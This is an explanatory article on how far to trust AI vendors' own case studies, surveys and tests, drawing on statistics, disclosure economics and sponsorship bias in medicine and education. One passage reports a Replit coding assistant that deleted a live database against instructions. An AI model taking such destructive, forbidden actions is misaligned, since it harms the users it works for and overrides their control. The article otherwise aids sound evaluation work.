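# Vendor-Run Case Studies as Evidence About AI Capability and Reliability

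## What vendor-run evidence is

Vendor-run evidence is material that companies publish about what their own AI products can do. It includes customer stories, user surveys, usage statistics, controlled experiments, accuracy figures and scores on standard tests. A *vendor* is any company that sells, or plans to sell, the system being described. OpenAI is the vendor of ChatGPT, Anthropic is the vendor of Claude, and a small firm that builds a legal assistant on either model is also a vendor. Buyers use this material to decide what to purchase, and economists use it because there is little other evidence on some questions. The same companies also run many of the tests meant to show whether their most advanced models are safe, so how far to trust a company's account of its own product matters for AI safety as much as for purchasing.

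Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) makes a typical claim, that Claude speeds up individual tasks by about 80% and that those tasks would take people about 90 minutes on average without it. Anthropic drew the tasks from 100,000 conversations on its own service. Nobody timed the work, so Claude estimated from the transcripts both how long a professional would have needed alone and how long the user took with help. The estimates leave out time people spent outside the chat checking and repairing the output, and Anthropic concedes that they may therefore overstate the savings. It also notes that earlier controlled experiments mostly found smaller savings. The 80% may still be informative, but it is a model's estimate of the time saved within the chat, not of the total time saved on the task.

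### The basic terms

Any claim about time saved depends on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people or tasks without the AI system. Anthropic's estimate uses 90 minutes as the counterfactual. If someone finished a task in 18 minutes with Claude's help, the saving against 90 minutes is 80%. If that person would have needed only 45 minutes alone, the saving is 60%. If they would never have done the task without Claude, they spent 18 extra minutes, though perhaps the result was worth the time.

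Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, since a person either used the system for a given task or did not. The usual remedy is a *randomized controlled trial* (RCT), an experiment that randomly assigns which people or tasks get the AI system. Suppose a firm randomly chooses 20 of 40 programmers to get an assistant and sets everyone the same job. The programmers with the assistant take 80 minutes on average and the others take 100. Apart from the assistant, the two groups differ only by chance, so the unassisted group's average can serve as an estimate of how long the assisted group would have taken without it.

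With so few people, though, chance can greatly affect the result. A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If the programmers' times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the usual 95% interval around that 20-minute saving runs from about 5 minutes lost to about 45 minutes saved. With 400 programmers and the same averages, it would run from 12 to 28 minutes saved, but an advertisement could print "20% faster" in both cases.

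A *success story*, which makes no such comparison, is a published account of one customer's good result with a product, chosen by the vendor. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) contains six. One is about Intercom, a customer-service software company whose telephone agent, built on OpenAI's technology, resolves 53% of calls from start to finish. The figure may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell how many other customers built telephone agents and did worse. The value of the published cases as evidence depends partly on the ones the vendor left out.

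A *vendor-run study* is one that the vendor designed, paid for, carried out or had the power to withhold. A clear example, from the same OpenAI publication, is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 client companies. OpenAI reports that users of its business product said it saved them 40 to 60 minutes per active day.

Readers are wary of such studies because of *conflict of interest*. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American doctors and medical researchers, defines this as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as valid research. The conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgment, so pointing one out is not an accusation, though people often take it as one. An economist who is paid by a vendor to measure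 the value of its product has a conflict of interest even if every number she publishes is right. The National Academies also count professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests, so an academic who has built a reputation on debunking AI products has a conflict too. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate.

Researchers with such ties sometimes reply that people should judge their results and ignore who employs them. The National Academies respond that most of the people affected cannot judge the results, and that the few who can may do so only after the harm is done. In AI, this response is very strong when a study relies on a large set of private conversations that no outsider may read, but weaker when a vendor releases its data and code, because outsiders can then redo the analysis.

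### Five powers over a study

Whether a study is "vendor-run" is a matter of degree, and medical publishing rules separate the parts of a study that a sponsor may influence. *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), calls for articles to name their sponsors and explain each sponsor's role in the design, the data collection and analysis, and the writing. Authors must also declare any restrictions on submitting the work and whether they had access to the data. CONSORT (2025), the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, has a similar item on the role of funders. In the funding note to *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that their funder reviewed the study's design but had no role in the data or the writing.

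Adapted to AI, these rules suggest five powers that one party may hold or several may share:

- paying for the study, and so deciding which questions get an answer at all;
- designing it, which includes choosing the tasks and the comparison;
- supplying the data or, for a test of a model, access to the model;
- analysing the results, where several defensible calculations may give different answers;
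- deciding whether anyone gets to read them.

A study can be independent of the vendor in some respects but not in others. In one invented case, a hospital buys a note-taking assistant with its own money, and its own statisticians run a careful trial on its own wards, but the purchase contract forbids the hospital to publish performance figures without the vendor's consent. The trial is independent in four respects, and its figures are probably accurate. But if ten hospitals sign the same contract and the vendor consents to publication of only the three best results, readers will overestimate how well the assistant performs.

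Suppose a university economist takes no funding from anyone, chooses her own question and is free to publish what she likes. She studies activity logs from an AI coding tool, but the vendor supplied the logs and chose which customers and months they cover. Her paper will have no vendor funding to declare and will look independent. However skilled her analysis is, it can't include customers who gave up on the tool before the logs begin.

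In a third case, a vendor pays for a trial but gives up control of it. An outside laboratory designs the trial, registers the plan publicly before starting, recruits the participants, and has a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. By the definition above, this is a vendor-run study because the vendor paid for it, while the economist's paper is not. Most readers would still do better to trust the vendor-funded trial over the economist's paper. The label "vendor-run" is a reason to check who controlled each part of a study, but it is little help in judging the evidence until that is known.

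Real cases are often more mixed than these. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, is a study of how people use Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work. Its title page lists Columbia, Wharton and Duke beside OpenAI. The data come from OpenAI, and a note discloses that two of the professors, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, worked on the paper as paid contractors for the company. Readers can infer something about the authors' training and reputation from the university names, but not who could have stopped publication.

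People who evaluate AI models often use a coarser scale. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from first-party evaluation (in-house) through second-party (under contract) to third-party (independent). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise links independence to having no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The scale is useful, but it sorts evaluators by their relationship to the company and doesn't always reflect who controls the data. For example, it would count the economist with the hand-picked logs as a third party.

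Independence in all five respects does not guarantee a good measurement, either. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults. A third of workers said they used AI at least monthly and that it saved them an hour or more a week. The university chose a far broader population than OpenAI's customers, which is an advantage because 55% of the workers did not use AI regularly, and a survey of a product's users cannot reach such people. But the hours saved are the workers' own estimates, as in OpenAI's survey, so any error people make in judging their own time will affect both.

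### Capability, reliability and benefit

A reader who knows who did what may still not know what a claim is about. "Our assistant drafts contracts in two minutes" could be about any of three things. *Capability* is whether the system can do the task at all, *reliability* is how often it does the task correctly in ordinary use, and *benefit* is what changes for the user as a result.

Suppose the assistant does draft contracts in two minutes, 90% of the drafts are sound, and a lawyer needs an hour to write a contract by hand. The lawyer cannot tell in advance which drafts are unsound, so she spends 25 minutes reading each one and rewrites the bad ones from scratch. Her average time per contract is 2 + 25 + (0.1 × 60) = 33 minutes, a saving of 45%. That is worthwhile, but it is less than half the 97% saving that the advertisement implied, even though the capability claim is true.

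In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a narrower sense of reliability that excludes the success rate. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they ask whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), withstands small changes in its conditions (robustness), gives warning when it is likely to fail (predictability) and keeps the damage small when it does (safety). To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task many times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average this over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two has the same 80% average success rate as one that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. This difference matters because a user can learn to avoid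 giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but has to check everything the second produces.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. One of their examples is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against instructions. A vendor could truthfully report a high success rate for a system with that fault.

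Anthropic's later figures show how much the distinction matters. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude sped up tasks with college-level prompts by a factor of 12 and completed them successfully 66% of the time. The company had earlier calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity. Allowing for failures lowered that estimate to 1.2 points on data from its chat service and 1.0 on data from the interface that businesses mostly use. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the success rates are again Claude's own judgments, and users tend to bring tasks they already expect to work. The growth figures are also projections rather than measurements of firms' output.

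### Two senses of contamination

People who test AI systems mostly use "contamination" to mean *training-data contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the data a model learned from. Suppose a university puts 500 law questions online, and a developer later trains its next model on web data that includes them. That model may score 95% partly from memory. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a tester with no ties to the developer will get the same inflated score from the same questions.

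*Evidence contamination* occurs when an interested party influences which evidence is produced, how it is measured or who sees it. Suppose a developer writes new questions that are in no model's training data, tries five ways of scoring the answers, and publishes the one that puts its own model ahead of its rivals. The evidence is contaminated even though the training data are not. New, secret questions address contaminated training data, but they don't stop a developer from picking among its results. Somebody else has to hold one or more of the five powers to prevent that.

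### Why vendors produce so much of it

For some kinds of evidence, outsiders publish more than vendors do. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of published evaluations, 211 of the 248 sources that appeared after a model's release came wholly from third parties and only 17 wholly from the model's own provider. An outsider can run many tests of that sort with little more than an ordinary account. It is harder for outsiders to learn what a product does for its customers, most obviously because they lack the vendor's data. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), OpenAI's researchers found that weekly requests to its most advanced models, per active business user, rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026. Nobody outside the company could have counted those requests. Outsiders can ask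 people how much they use AI, as the Northeastern group did, or recruit volunteers and watch them work.

Access is the next obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe too hard risk losing access or facing legal threats. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for good-faith independent evaluation. A trial with several hundred paid professionals, which a large AI company can easily afford, is also a large expense for a university department. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, which can give them a conflict of interest.

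New models also make study results go out of date quickly. OpenAI released three families of models in 2026, in April, July and September. A university team that began a trial with the April model, after months of grant applications and ethics approval, could easily have been two families behind before it finished its analysis. Vendors can complete a study much faster, because the data come from ordinary use of their products, but their results age just as quickly. Anthropic took the sample for its January 2026 figures in November 2025, mostly from conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had released the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5 by the time it published them. Anthropic (2026) notes that its next sample, in February 2026, fell in the same week as the release of another model.

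## How selection changes the weight of a result

A published result can be accurate and still give readers little reason to change their minds. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much reason it gives them. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reader updates her odds by multiplying them by this ratio. If she thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, her odds are 1 to 4. Evidence with a ratio of 6 raises them to 6 to 4, or 60%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves her at 20%, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such evidence neutral.

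Both probabilities depend on how the result reached the reader. The ratio is higher for a vendor that publishes whatever happens than for one that publishes only good news, even if both print the same sentence about the same customer.

### One success story from 200 customers

Suppose a vendor has 200 customers, and a buyer wants to know whether 30% of them succeed with the product or only 5% do. If she phones a random customer and hears of a success, that result is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 times as likely at the 30% rate as at the 5% rate. If the vendor picks the customer, she learns only that at least one customer succeeded, which is almost certain at either rate. Even at 5%, the chance that all 200 customers failed is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

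| Evidence | Probability if 30% succeed | Probability if 5% succeed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn customer succeeded | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| At least 1 of 200 succeeded | almost 1 | 0.99996 | about 1 |
| At least 6 of 200 succeeded | almost 1 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| At least 20 of 200 succeeded | almost 1 | 0.0027 | about 375 |
| Exactly 60 of 200 succeeded | 0.06 | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 10²⁸ |

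These figures assume that customers succeed or fail independently of one another. With 200 customers, the worse product would produce about ten successes anyway, so six success stories are hardly stronger evidence than one. Twenty stories would be strong evidence. With 2,000 customers, however, the worse product would produce about 100 successes, and the likelihood ratio for twenty stories would fall to about 1.

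A count of all 200 outcomes is nearly conclusive. Thirty or more successes favour the better product, 29 or fewer favour the worse one, and the chance that the count favours the wrong product is below one in a million in either case. This requires someone to define "success" before counting.

A single chosen story is very weak evidence of how often customers succeed, but it can still be good evidence that the product can do the job at all. If the buyer doubts that it can, one well-documented case may be enough to convince her.

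People respond to chosen successes much more strongly than a ratio of 1 would justify. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked participants to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar startup. Some participants first saw five successful founders who had graduated, and others saw five who had dropped out. Both groups saw the same five companies, each of which had a graduate and a dropout among its founders. Participants had to acknowledge that the examples were one-sided, and the researchers excluded anyone who got this wrong. Those who saw dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than those who saw graduates. The bonus was only a dollar, so a purchasing department might take more care, but the examples were just a table of names, without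 the storytelling that a marketing department would add.

Lifchits and colleagues also say that a sample of successes alone can support a conclusion only if it is representative of all successes and the reader knows how common the relevant feature is in the whole population. Suppose 60% of a random sample of a vendor's successful customers had their own engineering team, compared with 20% of all its customers. Then customers with such a team succeed more often, although the team may not be the cause.

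### The best five of 200

Success stories usually include a number, and selection distorts that number too. Suppose each of the 200 customers measures the change in its staff's output, and the product has no effect. The measurements will still vary because staff leave, demand changes and measurement is imperfect. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the vendor publishes the best five, those five will show an average gain of about 34 points.

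Suppose a product raises output by 10 points for each of 200 customers, and the measured gains are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 15 points. The five largest gains would average about 2.29 standard deviations, or 34 points, above the true effect. A vendor that published only those five would report an average gain of about 44 points, more than three quarters of it due to selection. The average of all 200 would usually be within about 2 points of the true effect.

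A significance test does not protect against this selection. If a reader treats the five customers as a random sample, the standard error of their average is 15 / √5, or 6.7 points, and +34 is more than five standard errors above zero. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proves that, when the true effect is zero, a reporter with *N* results to choose from can find one that passes a test at the 5% level with probability 1 − 0.95^*N*. That is 64% for 20 results and almost 100% for 200. Publishing the best 50 of the 200 customers would make the result look even more certain, because the average would fall to +19 but the apparent standard error would shrink to 2.1 points.

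### Other routes to a flattering result

Measuring the same five customers again a year later would expose much of the problem. If the variation was all luck, the expected average of the second measurements is the true effect, which is zero in the example. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it can also make a useless product look good. Suppose a support centre's satisfaction score averages 70, and half of any month's deviation from the average typically carries over to the next month. After a month at 50, the manager buys an AI assistant. Even if the assistant does nothing, the expected score for the following month is 60, and in a before-and-after comparison, the ten-point rise would look like the assistant's effect. Companies often buy new tools when something is going badly, so this may be common.

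*Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), an experiment on how researchers can tilt a trial, considers selective choice of the subjects, of who gets the treatment, and of which results to report. Selective reporting includes the choice of outcome. A pilot might record twenty outcomes, including speed, error rates, customer satisfaction and staff satisfaction. If the product affects none of them and the measures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A developer makes a similar choice when it privately tests many versions of a model and submits only the best score to a leaderboard.

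The weight of a result also depends on which comparison the vendor chooses. Suppose staff using a vendor's assistant close a ticket in 12 minutes. That is faster than last year's 20 minutes but slower than the 11 minutes staff take with a rival's assistant, and all three figures may be correct. A buyer choosing between the two assistants needs the rival's figure. A buyer deciding whether to use any assistant needs to know how long a ticket would take now without one, which may no longer be 20 minutes.

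*Early stopping* means checking the results as they arrive and ending the study once they look good. If a product has no effect, a single test at the 5% level will still find one, helpful or harmful, 5% of the time. If the researchers test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%, and with ten points to about 19%. Stopping when the results look good also tends to exaggerate the measured effect. Checking early is legitimate if the researchers set stricter thresholds beforehand to allow for it.

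Keen early adopters differ from other users before they try the product. Suppose the programmers who volunteer for a coding assistant already finished 12 tasks a week, while their colleagues finished 10. A comparison made after the launch will show a 20% advantage even if the assistant does nothing. A 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen) describes the medical equivalent, in which the healthiest patients take a new treatment. Good outcomes become more likely, but each one is weaker evidence that the treatment works. Keen users may also benefit more from the assistant than their colleagues would. In that case, even a well-run trial on volunteers would measure their benefit correctly but overestimate the benefit for everyone else.

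Randomization solves the first of these problems only if nobody can interfere with it. In slides on the same work, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) cite a 1995 finding by Schulz and others that medical trials with poorly concealed assignments showed treatment effects up to 41% larger. In an AI pilot, a manager who knows that the next person on the list will get the assistant could put her best employee there.

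Finally, *novelty* makes a short trial weak evidence about long-term use. People may work harder or pay more attention in the first weeks with a new tool. If an assistant saves 30 minutes a day in its first month and 10 minutes a day after that, a four-week pilot will show three times the lasting benefit. A short trial can also understate the benefit, because people who are still learning to use a tool may gain less at first than they will later.

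None of these routes requires anyone to lie, and several require no intention. Most research on how much sponsored studies gain from them comes from medicine.

### When silence is bad news

Buyers could in principle protect themselves by drawing conclusions from what a vendor leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with more he would have named a higher number. Sellers expect buyers to reason this way, so they disclose the truth.

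The same logic applies to a vendor that knows what share of its customers renew their contracts. A vendor with a 95% renewal rate gains by publishing it. Buyers then think less of the vendors that stay silent, so a vendor at 85% gains by publishing too, and this continues until only the vendors with the lowest rates have nothing to gain. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman whose customer can tell when he is withholding information.

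The argument makes two strong assumptions, that disclosure is free and that buyers can check it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can. A renewal rate is more like the diamond's weight if an auditor can see the contracts, while a statement such as "transformed our workflow" is more like the doctor's claim. A vendor may also stay silent because its customers' contracts forbid it to share the data, and buyers who assume the worst will underrate the vendor.

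Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. A young company may never have measured its customers' results, and a company with poor results can pretend the same. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) extends this point to large datasets, using a model in which sellers cannot invent data but can drop any observations, and buyers do not know how many there were at the start. For example, one vendor has 50 customers, of whom 15 succeeded, and publishes all the results. Another has 300 customers, of whom 15 succeeded, and leaves out 250 of the failures. Buyers see the same table from both and sensibly discount it, which hurts the honest small vendor and helps the large one. As buyers become surer of how much data each seller holds, the advantage of dropping observations disappears.

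Omissions are also harder to interpret when there is no room to report everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, and shows that in one equilibrium the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one she has heard. A web page with room for five of a vendor's 200 customers will omit 195 whether the product is good or bad, so the omission of any one customer is very weak evidence about the product.

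Real readers often fail to be sceptical enough even in simple cases. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold. Feedback might help a purchasing team that buys dozens of tools and tracks how each one turns out, but a company buying its first AI system has none to learn from.

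*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested the case where senders have limited room to show evidence. They could show one or three pieces from a pool that was sometimes no larger than that limit and sometimes as large as 50. Senders often hid bad evidence when they had room to show everything, but mostly filled the space with their best evidence when the pool was larger. Receivers rightly became more sceptical as the pool grew, but remained too optimistic. They misjudged hidden evidence and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. The receivers knew the size of the pool, which a buyer reading customer stories usually does not.

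This result implies that a rule forcing vendors to fill the available space does little, because vendors with plenty of evidence fill it anyway. If every vendor had to publish five customer results, for example, one with 200 would still publish its best five. Farina and colleagues add that compulsory disclosure can have mixed effects even when the pool of evidence is small. A minority of senders held back good evidence when they knew the truth was bad, so their silence was informative, and a mandate would remove that signal.

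### When selected data beat random data

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in the published version of *Strategic Sample Selection* that selected results can be worth at least as much as random ones. They compare the best *n* of *k* results with *n* results drawn at random, for a decision-maker who knows that selection took place.

Suppose the vendor in the second example publishes only its best result. If the buyer knows that it is the best of 200 and that results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, she can estimate the true effect by subtracting the expected 41 points of luck. This estimate is more precise than one random customer's result, with a standard deviation of about 6 points rather than 15, because the best of 200 normal results varies less from one set of 200 to the next than a single result does.

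Whether this works depends on the shape of the distribution. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the random variation at or below *x*, and *f*(*x*) its density there. The ratio *f*/*F* is the *reverse hazard rate*. When the true effect shifts every customer's result by the same amount, selection helps if the logarithm of *f*/*F* is concave, so its graph never bends upward. More generally, selection helps if the reverse hazard rate is log-supermodular, meaning that for any two possible true effects, the ratio of the rate under the larger effect to the rate under the smaller one rises with *x*.

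Roughly, the best result is more informative than a random customer's only if the upper tail of the distribution is thin enough. Normal and logistic distributions meet this condition. An exponential distribution, in which a few results are far above the rest, does not. If results vary exponentially with the same standard deviation of 15, the best of 200 has a standard deviation of about 19 points, so a random customer's result would be more informative. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case, where selection raises every result by a fixed amount and changes nothing else. If most customers gain little from an AI product and a few gain enormously, the exponential distribution is probably the better fit.

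*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, a sender with many true anecdotes tends to choose an extreme one, even though she almost certainly has one close to the truth. The receiver corrects for the bias but loses precision, and loses more when the distribution of anecdotes has fat tails. The results are compatible because the paper compares the extreme anecdote with the most representative one, which is much better evidence than a random draw. The paper also finds that a sender who can commit to a rule in advance will choose the representative anecdote. A vendor could do something similar by promising, before any results come in, to publish the case study of the customer with the median outcome.

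The hardest part of correcting for selection in practice is that the buyer has to know how many results the vendor chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the decision-maker, although selected data can still be better than random data in some cases. If a vendor has 2,000 customers and a product with no effect, its best five results average about +46 points, slightly more than the +44 from a vendor with 200 customers and a product that works. Printing the number of customers beside the five results would let readers tell these two cases apart.

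## How much sponsorship has inflated results in other fields

Researchers in education and medicine have measured how much better a product looks when its maker runs or pays for the study. The most useful measurements compare sponsored and independent studies of the same product. Comparing all sponsored studies with all independent ones is simpler, but the sponsored studies may cover different, and perhaps better, products.

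### The developer effect in education

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive that the US Department of Education launched in 2002 to help schools decide what to buy. Within the same program, studies that the developer conducted or funded had average effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies, a difference that Wolf and colleagues call the *developer effect*. An *effect size* here is the difference in average scores between pupils with and without the program, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If independent studies of a reading program found an effect size of 0.10, the developer's studies would find 0.17 at that ratio.

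Comparing developers' and independent researchers' studies of the same program rules out the possibility that their results differ only because they test different kinds of programs. If developers mostly tested one-to-one tutoring and independent researchers mostly tested textbooks, the developers' studies would show larger effects even if everyone reported honestly, because tutoring tends to produce larger gains. Studies of the same program can still differ in other ways. For example, a developer may send its own trainers into the schools it studies. The larger effect would then be real in those schools, but other schools that bought the program could not expect it.

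The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, described a 2019 draft of the analysis that covered 96 independent studies and 73 from developers. Only 18 programs had studies of both kinds. The gap within those programs was about 80% in the draft and 70% in the published version, so the exact figure is less certain than the existence of a gap.

The causes are also uncertain. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing studies. Independent researchers usually have a government or foundation funder who expects a report whatever the result, while developers can decide not to release one. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that developers probably label a failed trial a "pilot" and don't publish it. She also found a developer's study that had dropped some pupils from the program group after random assignment.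 If those pupils were struggling, dropping them would raise the group's average without anyone having learned more.

### Who writes the test

Developers also often write the tests for their own programs. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin studied this practice in 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes from the same archive. According to EdCentral, they distinguished between tests written by the program's developer, tests written by the study's own researchers, and independent tests, which covered either a whole subject or only part of one. Effects were larger on average when the test's writers had a potential stake in the program, and differences in study quality did not appear to explain this.

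Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used pupils' answers to individual questions to study why effects are larger on researchers' own tests than on independent ones. Across 54 outcomes from 32 randomized trials, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations. One possible cause is uneven gains across questions. For example, a program might teach twenty particular words and its test might ask about some of them, so pupils would gain a lot on those questions and little on the others. Uneven gains did predict larger effects, but accounting for them reduced the gap only to 0.12. They also cite an analysis of 15 trials in which removing a single question from one test cut the measured effect by 40%.

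A test that closely matches a program can be fair. A course on fractions should improve pupils' skill with fractions, and a general mathematics test might miss a real gain. But a school that needs better general mathematics results can't assume that a higher fractions score means it will get them.

Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, examined 645 studies and found effects about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests. An academic with no commercial interest can therefore get a flattering result by writing the test, just as a vendor can, so a buyer should check who wrote the test as well as who paid for the study.

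### Sponsored drug trials

The standard summary for medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and four colleagues updated in 2017 for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, which according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* compare more than 8,000 trials. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

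These ratios measure how often results are favourable, while Wolf's 1.7 measures how large the effects are. If 60% of independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did, not that the drug appeared 27% more effective. Nineteen papers compared effect sizes, but they reported them too differently for the reviewers to combine.

Ordinary quality ratings do not explain the gap. They cover things like whether researchers randomized properly, hid the next assignment from staff and followed patients to the end. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these points, and sponsored studies more often had satisfactory *blinding* (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). A trial can score well on all of this even if it compares the sponsor's drug with a weak rival, or if the company ran five good trials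 and published only two. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies, with a ratio of 0.83, so it is risky to read only the summary of a sponsored study.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders, which is the medical equivalent of the same-program comparison. It draws on 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those 14 trials, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

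To measure the sponsorship effect, she takes a drug's advantage over its comparator in trials that its maker sponsored and subtracts its advantage in other trials. In trials that the maker of paroxetine sponsored, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to a placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 14 points. Across all the drug pairs, it was 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average measured advantage.

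Oostrom could also test explanations that the education data did not rule out. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were similar in length, dosage and the kinds of patients enrolled, and adjusting for these made little difference. Adding unpublished trials shrank the effect substantially, and she concludes that selective publication explains most of it. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require *preregistration*, a public record of a trial's plan before it starts. Other norms changed in the same period, so preregistration may not explain the whole decline.

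The estimated sponsorship effect also depended on the baseline. It was 39% of the average advantage when the baseline was trials with no company sponsor, and 83% when Oostrom used only differences among industry-funded trials. The second figure is higher because a rival's trial tends to favour the rival. Buyers who compare two AI vendors' tests of each other's products face the same problem, because neither test is a neutral baseline.

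Sponsorship does not always go with larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol drugs, found smaller effects in the industry-sponsored studies. Those studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 nonindustry studies), although chance could account for that difference.

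### A research team can matter without a sponsor

Evidence from software engineering suggests that results can depend heavily on who does the work, even when no company is paying. *Researcher bias* (Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, 2014) analysed 600 results from 42 studies of software that predicts which parts of a program contain faults. Most of the studies aimed to find the best *classifier*, or prediction algorithm, but the choice of classifier accounted for 1.3% of the variation in performance, while the research group accounted for 31%.

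Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh, Hassan and Matsumoto objected in 2016 that research groups tend to reuse the same data, so a team that always works with an easy data set may get good results because of the data. When the four reanalysed only the results from the Eclipse data set, the research group's share fell to 3.6%, compared with 2.4% for the classifier.

Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors’ Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”*, pointed out that the Eclipse results were only 21% of their data and came from 7 of the 23 groups. They repeated the analysis on 351 results from the NASA family of data sets, where the group accounted for 21.2% and the classifier for 4.9%. This answers part of the objection, but the family contains several data sets, and teams may have differed in which ones they used. The 31% probably overestimates the research group's own influence. The group still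 mattered more than the classifier in both subsets, though only slightly in Eclipse.

Shepperd and colleagues accept that the research group may be a proxy for other factors, such as expertise. A team that has spent years on one algorithm will get better results from it than from a competitor's. They recommend joint studies, in which experts in each method apply it themselves, and blind analysis, in which the analysts don't know which results belong to which method. A vendor's engineers, who know how to prompt their own model but have little time to learn a rival's, could unintentionally distort a comparison in the same way.

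### Direct measurements for AI products

Direct comparisons of AI product studies with and without industry funding come mainly from medical imaging. In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. In four industry-funded studies of the software working alone, its sensitivity (the share of real fractures it found) was 0.94 and its specificity (the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly cleared) was 0.86. In 11 studies without industry funding, the figures were 0.89 and 0.90.

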